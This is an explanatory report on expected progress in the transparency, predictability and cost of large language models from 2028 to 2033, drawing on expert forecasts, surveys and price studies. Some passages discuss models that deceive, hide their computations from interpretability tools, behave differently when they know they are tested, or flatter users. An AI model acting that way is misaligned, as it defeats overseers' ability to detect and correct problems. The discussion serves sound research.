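# Expected medium-term progress in the transparency, predictability and cost of large language models

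## What transparency, predictability and cost mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People who buy, build on or regulate them want to know whether, in the coming years, anyone will be able to tell why a model gave a particular answer (transparency), whether its behaviour will be steady enough to rely on (predictability), and what it will cost. Each of these terms covers several quantities that can diverge, so a forecast that models will become "cheaper" or "more transparent" is vague unless the forecaster specifies which quantity.

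### How a model produces text

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but other languages often need more tokens. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. Sellers charge by the token, so the same content can cost more in German than in English.

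Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds that to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", this time assigning 0.77 to "the". This repeats until the answer is complete. The model answers questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most probable continuation is Darwin's name.

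The model computes the probabilities in a very large calculation that uses fixed numbers called parameters, of which Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text (over 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Developers then refine the model with sample answers and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automated check. They may also write principles for how the model should answer and train it to follow them. Nobody sets the parameters by hand, so developers end up with a working model but no explanation of how its parameters produce its answers, which causes much of the difficulty with transparency.

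Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Training is mostly an upfront expense, whereas inference costs money at every use, and spending more on training can make inference cheaper. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, developers often train a smaller model for longer because a very big one is expensive every time somebody prompts it.

A frontier model is at or near the highest capability available at a given date, so a model can stop being one without changing. Claude Fable 5.2 is a frontier model at the end of 2026, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, presents it as the company's most capable generally available model for technical fields. An open-weight model has parameters that its developer has published, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Several companies can then compete to sell access to the same model, and outside researchers can examine its internals.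 But nobody, not even the developer, can recall an open-weight model after release, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Reasoning models produce intermediate text, called written reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. This text consists of ordinary tokens, and OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* puts their number at a few hundred to tens of thousands per response. OpenAI bills them at the output rate but does not show them to the customer, who can ask for a summary instead. In a sample usage record in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so most of the output billed was hidden from the customer.

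An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. The model writes an instruction, surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 running engineering work for days and coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Each step requires another round of inference, usually with much of the earlier text as input, so token counts rise quickly. A mistake at one step can also spoil all the later ones.

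### Transparency

Disclosure is what a developer tells outsiders about a model's data, training, testing and use. An auditor can measure it by listing facts a developer could publish and counting how many it has. Disclosure depends on decisions, so a law, a lawsuit or a change of management could alter it within months. Protecting trade secrets gives developers a reason to disclose less.

Interpretability means explaining a model's outputs from its internal computations. Management cannot achieve this just by deciding to disclose more, because the developer may not have the explanation either. A company could publish its training data, its code and all its parameters and still be unable to explain why the model refused one request and granted another. Conversely, researchers can study the internals of an open-weight model whose developer has never revealed its training data. Researchers can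 measure progress in interpretability by how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for, and by whether altering the part that the explanation identifies changes the behaviour as expected.

Anyone can read a model's written reasoning, but it may not show what determined the answer. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a reasoning model answers a riddle about something dark that ends up ground and then drowned. The text considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rates the pencil and the candle as good fits, and settles on the coffee bean as a better one. This comparison may have produced the answer, or the internal computation may have favoured "coffee bean" from the start, in which case the comparison made no difference. A reader cannot tell which from the text alone. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. To test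 it, an experimenter has to know something about the cause independently of the text. One way is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Predictability

A model's usual score is its average success rate, which leaves out most of what a user needs to plan. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One fails the same 30 every time, so a manager can give those to a person, but the other fails a different 30 on each run, and someone has to check all 100. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take this distinction from aviation, nuclear power and car making, where engineers assess reliability separately from average performance.

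Consistency is behaving the same way when the same task is run again under the same conditions. This can apply to the result, the sequence of actions, or the time and money used. Sampling is the obvious source of variation, and a programmer can switch it off by always taking the most probable token, but answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round (with three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250), and this makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of addition. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up the sums. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A tiny difference may tip the choice between two nearly equal tokens, which changes the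 starting point for all the text that follows. The paper also describes how engineers can keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, though this slows the model somewhat. That would make the text repeatable but no more accurate.

A dependable agent should also respond consistently when users word the same request differently. For example, it should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same idea to changes in an agent's surroundings, such as a database returning its columns in a new order or a tool timing out.

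A model that sometimes fails is much easier to use if it gives a usable warning. The warning is based on the model's stated confidence, for example "80 percent sure", which needs both calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 80 percent of answers marked "80 percent" are right. It discriminates if it separates tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. A model can have either property without the other. For example, if it succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and marks every one "80 percent", its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only for this kind of warning, but the word ordinarily has a broader meaning.

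Predictability also covers foreseeing how a new model will behave once released. The developer has to extrapolate from earlier models or pre-release tests to how the new one will behave when large numbers of people use it for purposes nobody tested. Good results on consistency do not help much with this, since they come from a model that already exists. Some abilities may appear abruptly from one model to the next. A model's recognition that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, can also make its behaviour in tests unrepresentative of its behaviour afterwards.

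### Cost

Sellers advertise a price per token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. One model can have several such prices. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million for input that the server has recently processed and stored, and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges half as much for slower processing, twice as much for faster processing, and extra for very long inputs.

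Token prices are hard to compare across years because the models keep changing. Price at constant performance accounts for this by tracking the lowest price at which any available model reaches the same score on the same test. It can fall steeply while the price of the newest model stays flat or rises.

Cost per task is what it takes to get one finished piece of work. For a single attempt the calculation is simple, and *Artificial Effort* (2026) uses it in this form, adding up the runs where there are several:

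cost of an attempt = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

Reasoning counts as output in the cost formula. The formula can be hard to apply because usage records may be incomplete. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, some providers' usage records had no field for stored input, so the cost figures for those models are upper bounds. The cost of a finished task also includes failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, the average cost of a finished task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. For example, if an attempt costs 50 cents and succeeds half the time, a finished task costs a dollar on average. This calculation assumes that detecting failures costs nothing and that retrying can help. If an agent always fails the same tasks, retrying them adds cost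 without completing them.

Total spending can grow even when every unit price falls, because it is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks. For a developer, it also includes training.

These measures can move in different directions, as a hypothetical example shows. A law firm uses a model to check contracts. The model costs $10 per million tokens, the lowest price on the market for its level of accuracy, and uses 50,000 tokens per contract, so each contract costs 50 cents. Two years later the firm switches to a more accurate reasoning model that costs $5 per million tokens but uses 200,000 tokens per contract, so each contract costs $1. Pleased with the results, the firm sends it 3,000 contracts a month instead of 1,000, and its monthly bill rises from $500 to $3,000. Meanwhile, another seller offers the old level of accuracy for $1 per million tokens. Over the two years, the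 firm's price per token halved, the price at constant performance fell by 90 percent, the cost per contract doubled and total spending rose sixfold. If the developer hides the extra 150,000 tokens of reasoning, the firm can also read a smaller share of what the model writes, even though the answers have improved.

### The medium term, and the evidence about it

Medium term means roughly two to seven years from December 2026, or from the end of 2028 to the end of 2033. The range starts at two years because a data center drawing a gigawatt of power takes about that long to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Many of the large sites that will be running in 2028 must therefore already be under way, and a shorter forecast would mostly concern decisions that companies have already made. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a chip factory takes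 three to five years to build, so today's investments in chip production will begin to take effect around the middle of the range.

Organizations that take years to adopt a model also need medium-term forecasts. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems which match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and staff training. A hospital that starts planning now will therefore face the prices and failure rates of about 2030. Several generations of models will have been replaced by then, so it is better to forecast quantities than to name products. The upper limit of the medium term is less definite. Epoch AI expects computing power to keep growing at its present rate through 2030, and Bengio and colleagues consider later years even harder to forecast, so an estimate for 2033 should have a much wider margin than one for 2029.

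Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Price records show what sellers have charged, but not why. Engineering and economic models can explain a fall in cost and suggest where it might stop, if their assumptions hold. Market data show what buyers spend after discounts and changes in usage. Repeated trials measure how much an existing model varies on a chosen set of tasks. The direct test of foresight is to record a prediction before a model's release and compare it with what happens. Experiments that alter a model's internals can establish that a particular part causes a particular behaviour. A single test can prove that a model's written reasoning omitted something decisive, but no number of clean tests can prove that it omits nothing. Audits of disclosure count what companies publish without checking whether it is true. Experts' forecasts can address all three properties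 and draw on knowledge that no dataset contains, but until the forecast date they are evidence of what experts believe. Using measurements of past and present models to forecast 2030 requires an assumption about which trends will continue, which must itself be justified.

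## Surveys and stated forecasts: what experts expect

Few people have made checkable forecasts about the transparency, predictability or cost of language models. The best-known forecasts about interpretability come from the head of one AI company, a researcher at another, and a startup that works on the problem. A group of researchers has also surveyed the AI field about it. An investor and the head of OpenAI have both given figures for the fall in costs. Forecasters have paid less attention to predictability, but they have answered related questions, such as how long a task a model will be able to finish 80% of the time.

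### Interpretability: a target for 2027 and the doubts about it

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set his company the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much as doctors use MRI scans. A developer would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, correct it with more training, and scan it again to check that the correction had worked.

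Amodei was confident because researchers had recently learned to pick out individual concepts inside a model and trace how some led to others. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it, and some of the teams that found it had used interpretability tools. But he acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found just over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small one might contain a billion.

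Amodei argued that understanding is in a race with capability. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing of how such systems work. Yet even if these systems arrive in 2027 and the reliable scan arrives at the earliest date he gave, the scan would come three years too late. Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field and governments to make companies disclose their safety practices. He also wanted limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of that time to work on interpretability. That lead is shorter than the three-year gap, so his plan also depends on the research going faster than he was willing to predict.

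The 2027 goal will be hard to score. Amodei did not list the problems that "most" refers to or attach a percentage to "reliably". The date is also unclear, since "by 2027" could mean before January 2027, less than a month away, or before the end of that year. Anthropic could make the goal measurable by planting, for example, 100 flaws of agreed kinds in a model and counting how many an outside team finds. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in training.

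Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic in May 2025. He forecast that no current line of research, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He suggested a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of "highly reliable". He was replying to a common argument, which he had once accepted, that examiners should look at a model's internal computations because a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily. Nanda thought that people who argued this way were holding tests of behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability.

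Some of his reasons concern the state of the tools, which capture only part of what happens in a model. Researchers can also misread the part they capture. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. Nobody has an independent record of what a model is computing, so researchers must check their explanations against substitute measures and cannot easily tell how much progress they have made. Models also seem to contain many untidy special-case rules alongside the cleaner structures that researchers have described.

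Better tools might fix much of that, but it would still be difficult to prove that a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one would be definite evidence, but an examiner who finds none may have missed it. Nanda did not know whether understanding 99 percent of a model would be enough to rule one out. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools don't detect them.

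Nanda was not very sure of this forecast, because AI systems may do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research and he felt unable to predict the results. He also wanted interpretability research to continue, since an unreliable check helps if it catches some of what other checks miss.

Nanda's forecast and Amodei's 2027 goal could both come true. A tool that finds 70 percent of a model's problems finds most of them but still falls far short of 99.9 percent. The two men disagree more about the long run, where Amodei expects something close to a dependable scan and Nanda expects a collection of partial checks. Both focus mainly on finding dangerous tendencies, which is only part of transparency. Amodei mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. A scan that found no serious flaws in a model would not explain why the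 model rejected a particular applicant.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, interviewed Nanda later in 2025 and summed up his view as being that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, simple detectors that researchers train to recognise a particular concept in a model's internal numbers. In December, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that his team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. It now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on test tasks. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, in which a simple technique worked better than complex ones. The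 move is stronger evidence of what Nanda believes than his essay was, because he has committed his team's time to it. It also makes a full explanation of a large model a little less likely, because one of the leading teams has stopped trying for it.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more hopeful, though it has an obvious interest in persuading customers and investors that the problem can be solved. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho points out that models often organise what they learn in ways that people can recognise. Researchers have found, for example, that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Researchers can also read every number in a model and repeat any experiment as often as their budget allows, which no biologist can do with a living cell, and they can hand much of the tedious labelling to AI.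 Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so he thought the field had barely started.

Unlimited access makes experiments faster, but as Nanda points out, there is still no independent record of what the numbers mean. The field's small size is a reason to expect faster progress if more people join, but it is weak evidence about how far that progress can go. Ho himself writes that success is "not guaranteed" and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain. He sets no date, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong.

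Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Amodei wrote that the company would try to gain an advantage from interpretability in industries that value explanations, and that it was investing in interpretability startups. Nanda has spent years in the field and leads a team in it, so his pessimism goes against his own interest. That is a reason to give it somewhat more weight.

### What AI researchers expected for 2028

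The largest survey on the subject has a question that fits this period closely. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They asked 912 of them about typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, and whether users would be able to "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". They explained that the AI would have to give an accurate account of how it had reached its decision, in terms that people can follow. The choice itself did not have to be right. The later journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), gives the full set of answers, which add up to 101 because of rounding:

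| Chance that users will be able to know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of researchers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10 percent) | 26 |
| Unlikely (10 to 40 percent) | 35 |
| About even | 20 |
| Likely (60 to 90 percent) | 15 |
| Very likely (above 90 percent) | 5 |

If each answer is at the midpoint of its range, the average is about 36 percent. The respondents as a group were therefore doubtful but did not rule it out.

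The question sets a high bar because it concerns ordinary users and typical systems. Anthropic could meet its 2027 goal with specialists and expensive tools, and the right answer for 2028 could still be no. The question also covers explanations that the AI gives of itself, so it is partly about faithfulness. The researchers answered before reasoning models existed and before most of the work that encouraged Amodei, so they might answer differently now. Grace and colleagues did not say how to check whether an explanation gave the true reasons, so people may disagree in 2028 about who was right.

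Grace and colleagues also asked whether, in 2043, at least some state-of-the-art systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance, compared with "unlikely" for the related question about 2028. That is a small change for fifteen more years, especially since the 2043 condition is easier to meet, requiring only some systems rather than typical ones.

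Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. They checked for bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, though people with strong views on AI may still have been more likely to answer. The wording of the questions is a bigger worry. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and the other half gave the chance by a given year. The first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the second group. When the researchers asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates' estimates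 of the risk of AI destroying humanity differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

Given these results, the difference between, say, 35 and 45 percent on the 2028 question means little. The broad pattern of responses is more trustworthy, because three times as many respondents chose one of the two pessimistic answers as one of the two optimistic ones.

### Cost: tenfold a year

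The best-known estimate of how fast prices are falling comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), by Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller found the cheapest model each month that reached a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. For a score of 42, that was GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens in November 2021, and a small open-weight model at 6 cents three years later. This is a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, the price had fallen 62-fold since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about twelvefold a year.

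Appenzeller was much more careful about the future, though people often quote this as a forecast. He called the future "very hard to predict", expected prices to keep falling, and warned that the rate might slow. Computing prices fell steadily for decades because engineers kept fitting more transistors on a chip, whereas the price of running language models has fallen for several separate reasons, some of which have limits. For example, engineers have saved money by storing each parameter in fewer bits, going from 16 towards 4, but they cannot remove another 12 bits. Competition between companies that host the same open-weight models has also cut profit margins, which can't shrink forever.

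Andreessen Horowitz makes its money by backing startups, and Appenzeller ends by saying he looks forward to working with founders who will use the cheaper models. That gives him a reason to choose a striking measure. This incentive is less of a concern for his arithmetic, which anyone can check against published prices.

In February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the broader claim that the cost of using AI of any given level "falls about 10x every 12 months" (Altman 2025, *Three Observations*). He gave no date at which this would stop. In the full passage, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Altman's evidence is that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over sixteen to eighteen months, that is roughly thirty- to fortyfold a year, much faster than the tenfold rate he claimed. His example is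 also weaker evidence than Appenzeller's series because it compares only two models from one company.

Another of Altman's observations helps explain why a tenfold annual fall in cost might not make the newest models cheap. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed. If a step takes ten times the resources, and the cost of any given level falls tenfold a year, then in a year the next level up would cost what the present level costs today. Appenzeller had noticed a similar pattern at OpenAI, whose leading model in late 2024, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

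By July 2025 Altman was saying that it looked as if "we're about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'" (Fortune, 2025). He did not say how cheap, or for which models, and in December 2026 OpenAI still charges by the token. It sells AI and gains if customers plan around plentiful supply, so the phrase is better read as advertising than as a forecast.

Small differences in the annual rate of price decline compound into large ones over the medium term. A level of performance that costs $10 per million tokens today will cost 10 cents at the end of 2028 if the price falls tenfold a year, and $1.11 if it falls threefold a year. By the end of 2033, the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 4,500. A buyer planning for 2028 can cope with that year's uncertainty, but a forecast for 2033 that simply extends the tenfold rate is of little use.

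Independent forecasters have done little to narrow the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) lists recent topics ranging from robotics to geopolitics, but the list doesn't include interpretability or the price of inference.

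Cost is also part of a LEAP question about artificial general intelligence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, with inference costing at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. For most of them, that is well beyond the medium term, but it is unclear from their answers whether they expected cost or ability to cause the delay.

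### Predictability: will more capable models be steadier?

The LEAP question that comes closest to predictability is about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The research organization METR measures time horizons on software tasks, usually at a 50 percent success rate but also at 80 percent. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

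The experts and superforecasters expect models to become capable enough to do day-long software tasks fairly dependably by about the start of the medium term. Whether that counts as reliable depends on the job. A model at this level would still fail one task in five, and its time horizon would not show whether it fails the same tasks every time.

The 80 percent figure also does not always rise with the 50 percent one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured that model's 50 percent time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, but its 80 percent horizon at only 27 minutes. Earlier in the year, GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, in METR figures quoted by a forum commenter called tdko. The length of task a model could do half the time had therefore doubled, while the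 length it could do four times out of five had hardly changed. The estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes is very uncertain, because METR had few long tasks to test with.

The 80 percent figure was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened in April 2026, and on May 8 METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the current version of the test uses a larger set of tasks, which may account for some of the rise since 2025, but the figure doubled during the survey itself. One or two more doublings would take it to eight hours, so the experts' date of 2030 looks late.

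Other forecasters doubt that capable models will be predictable in a wider sense. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 81 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 could talk like a human expert on most topics. Yet 69 percent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would frequently behave in ways that surprise people, and 82 percent that they would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. About half the respondents or more must therefore have expected both expertise and frequent surprises. A system can still be reliable when it surprises people, as a chess program is when it consistently wins with moves a grandmaster didn't expect.

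Amodei does not expect capability alone to solve the problem either. He argues that developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour while they do not understand a model's mechanisms, and that this keeps AI out of work where a few mistakes could do great damage. Ho makes a similar case, citing an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, after which the chatbot began to flatter people and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had sensed before the release that something was off, but they could not find the cause. Both Amodei and Ho would like companies to buy interpretability, which may influence their arguments, but the incident still shows that pre-release testing can miss a change that ordinary users notice quickly.

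LEAP's forecasters also expect serious failures. In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event, caused by AI, that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians puts the chance of one by 2031 at roughly 15 percent. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Only the errors have much to do with reliability, so the 15 percent figure overstates the chance they give to a disaster caused by unreliable models.

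An early LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, which is a different quantity. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25 percent for rapid progress despite believing it will not happen. The blogger titotal explained the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. The time horizon question does not have this flaw, because it concerns a number that METR publishes.

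### Forecasts that have come due

Most of these forecasts are for future dates, and the few that can already be checked are mainly about capability. Those few are still useful for judging how far forecasters tend to miss and in which direction.

One forecast came from *AI 2027*, a scenario whose outlook Epoch AI and its partners summarise as automated AI research leading to a surge in capabilities. According to tdko, its fastest curve had the 80 percent time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software, the scenario forecast a score of 85 percent by the end of the month in which tdko was writing. The best model at the time scored 75 percent.

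The LEAP panel made the opposite mistake months later. It forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, Mythos had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, passing the public's median and coming close to the other two.

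The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 were further off. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by around 2050. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, arrived in November 2026. The forecast allowed for an early success, but few of the respondents can have expected one within about three years.

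These misses run in both directions, so moving every date forward would not correct the remaining forecasts. They are also better evidence about capability than about transparency. Others could check the proof of the mathematicians' problem, and METR can score the results of its tasks, so developers could train models towards such goals and see at once whether they had succeeded. Researchers who try to explain a model have no known correct answer to check against, as Nanda pointed out, so a surprise as large as the one in mathematics is less likely in interpretability.

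## Price records: how fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

Appenzeller and Altman each estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Researchers have since tested that figure with more models, more exams and better records of past prices. For the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, their central estimates of the yearly fall in price range from about 5-fold to about 50-fold, and the later studies are towards the lower end. Estimates for the whole market are lower still, and some are below twofold.

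### Building a price series

The basic method is to choose a test and a score, find the cheapest model that had reached that score by each date, and fit an exponential curve to the prices. Epoch AI published the data behind its study *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), so readers can follow one series through these steps.

The test in this example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. The score is 33 percent, which GPT-4 reached in March 2023 and which is not far above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI gave each model a single price, an average that gives the input token price three times the weight of the output token price. For Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 for input and $40 for output, this would be $16.

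Epoch AI then went through the models in order of release, keeping a model only if it scored at least 33 percent and cost less than every earlier model that had reached that score. Six models met both conditions. Claude 3 Opus scored high enough but was excluded because, at $30, it cost more than models already on sale.

| Model | Release | Score (percent) | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
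| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53 | $0.12 |

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

ln(price) = a − b × (years since the first model)

A straight line in logarithms means that the price falls by the same factor, e^b, every year. Here b is about 3.7 and e^3.7 is about 40, so Epoch AI reported that the price fell by a factor of 40 per year.

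Comparing only the first and last prices gives a slower decline, about 26-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts above the first price, at $53, and ends below the last one, at 8 cents. The price also fell unevenly, dropping 46-fold in eleven weeks in the spring of 2024 and then by one cent in the next seven months. Because the annual rate averages a few sudden drops, it is a poor guide to any particular quarter.

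### From 9 to 900 times a year

Epoch AI repeated the procedure for several scores on each of six tests. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The observed price drops behind those two extremes differ less than the annual rates. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell most slowly, dropping 27-fold in eighteen months. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, dropping about 60-fold in seven months. Annualizing the second figure means assuming that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months.

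The figure of 900 times a year also depends heavily on one test result. The series has only four models, the fewest that Epoch AI accepted, and the last, Phi 4, scored exactly the 53 percent required. Scores on this test have a standard error of about three points. If Phi 4 had scored 52 percent, two later models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, would have replaced it, and the same calculation would have given about 150 times a year.

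Epoch AI warned that the fastest price declines were recent and might not last. When it used only prices from 2024 onwards, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. The median of 50 is therefore a better summary than either extreme, but it comes from only 36 separate prices, many of which appear in several series.

### Pricing a whole test run

Price per token is misleading when models use very different numbers of tokens. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study for this reason. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach a score of roughly 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost a little over three times as much, but the total cost of reaching that score fell by nearly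 two-thirds.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, November 2025, revised March 2026) avoided the problem by pricing whole test runs. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price available at the time. The old prices came from archived copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover a practice version of the American mathematics competition AIME, the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, and GPQA Diamond.

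Instead of fixing one score and discarding most models, Gundlach and colleagues used a regression that adjusts for the score:

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + ε

- The left side is the logarithm of what it cost to run one model through the whole test at one date. A model appears more than once if its price changed.
- β₀ is a constant that sets the general level of cost.
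- β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at any one time. The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near the top. Going from 90 to 95 percent counts nearly four times as much as going from 50 to 55, because the last few points usually take much more computing.
- β₂ is the result of interest, the yearly change in log cost for models with the same score. For the cheapest models on GPQA Diamond it is about −1.67, and e^1.67 is 5.3, so a run became 5.3 times cheaper each year.
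- ε is everything else that makes a run cheap or dear, such as a model that its developer designed for speed.

The team ran this once for all models and once without those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The results below include 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Test | Fall per year, cheapest models | Fall per year, all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 times (2.1 to 6.8) |
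| Practice AIME | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 times (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 times (0.4 to 6.9) |

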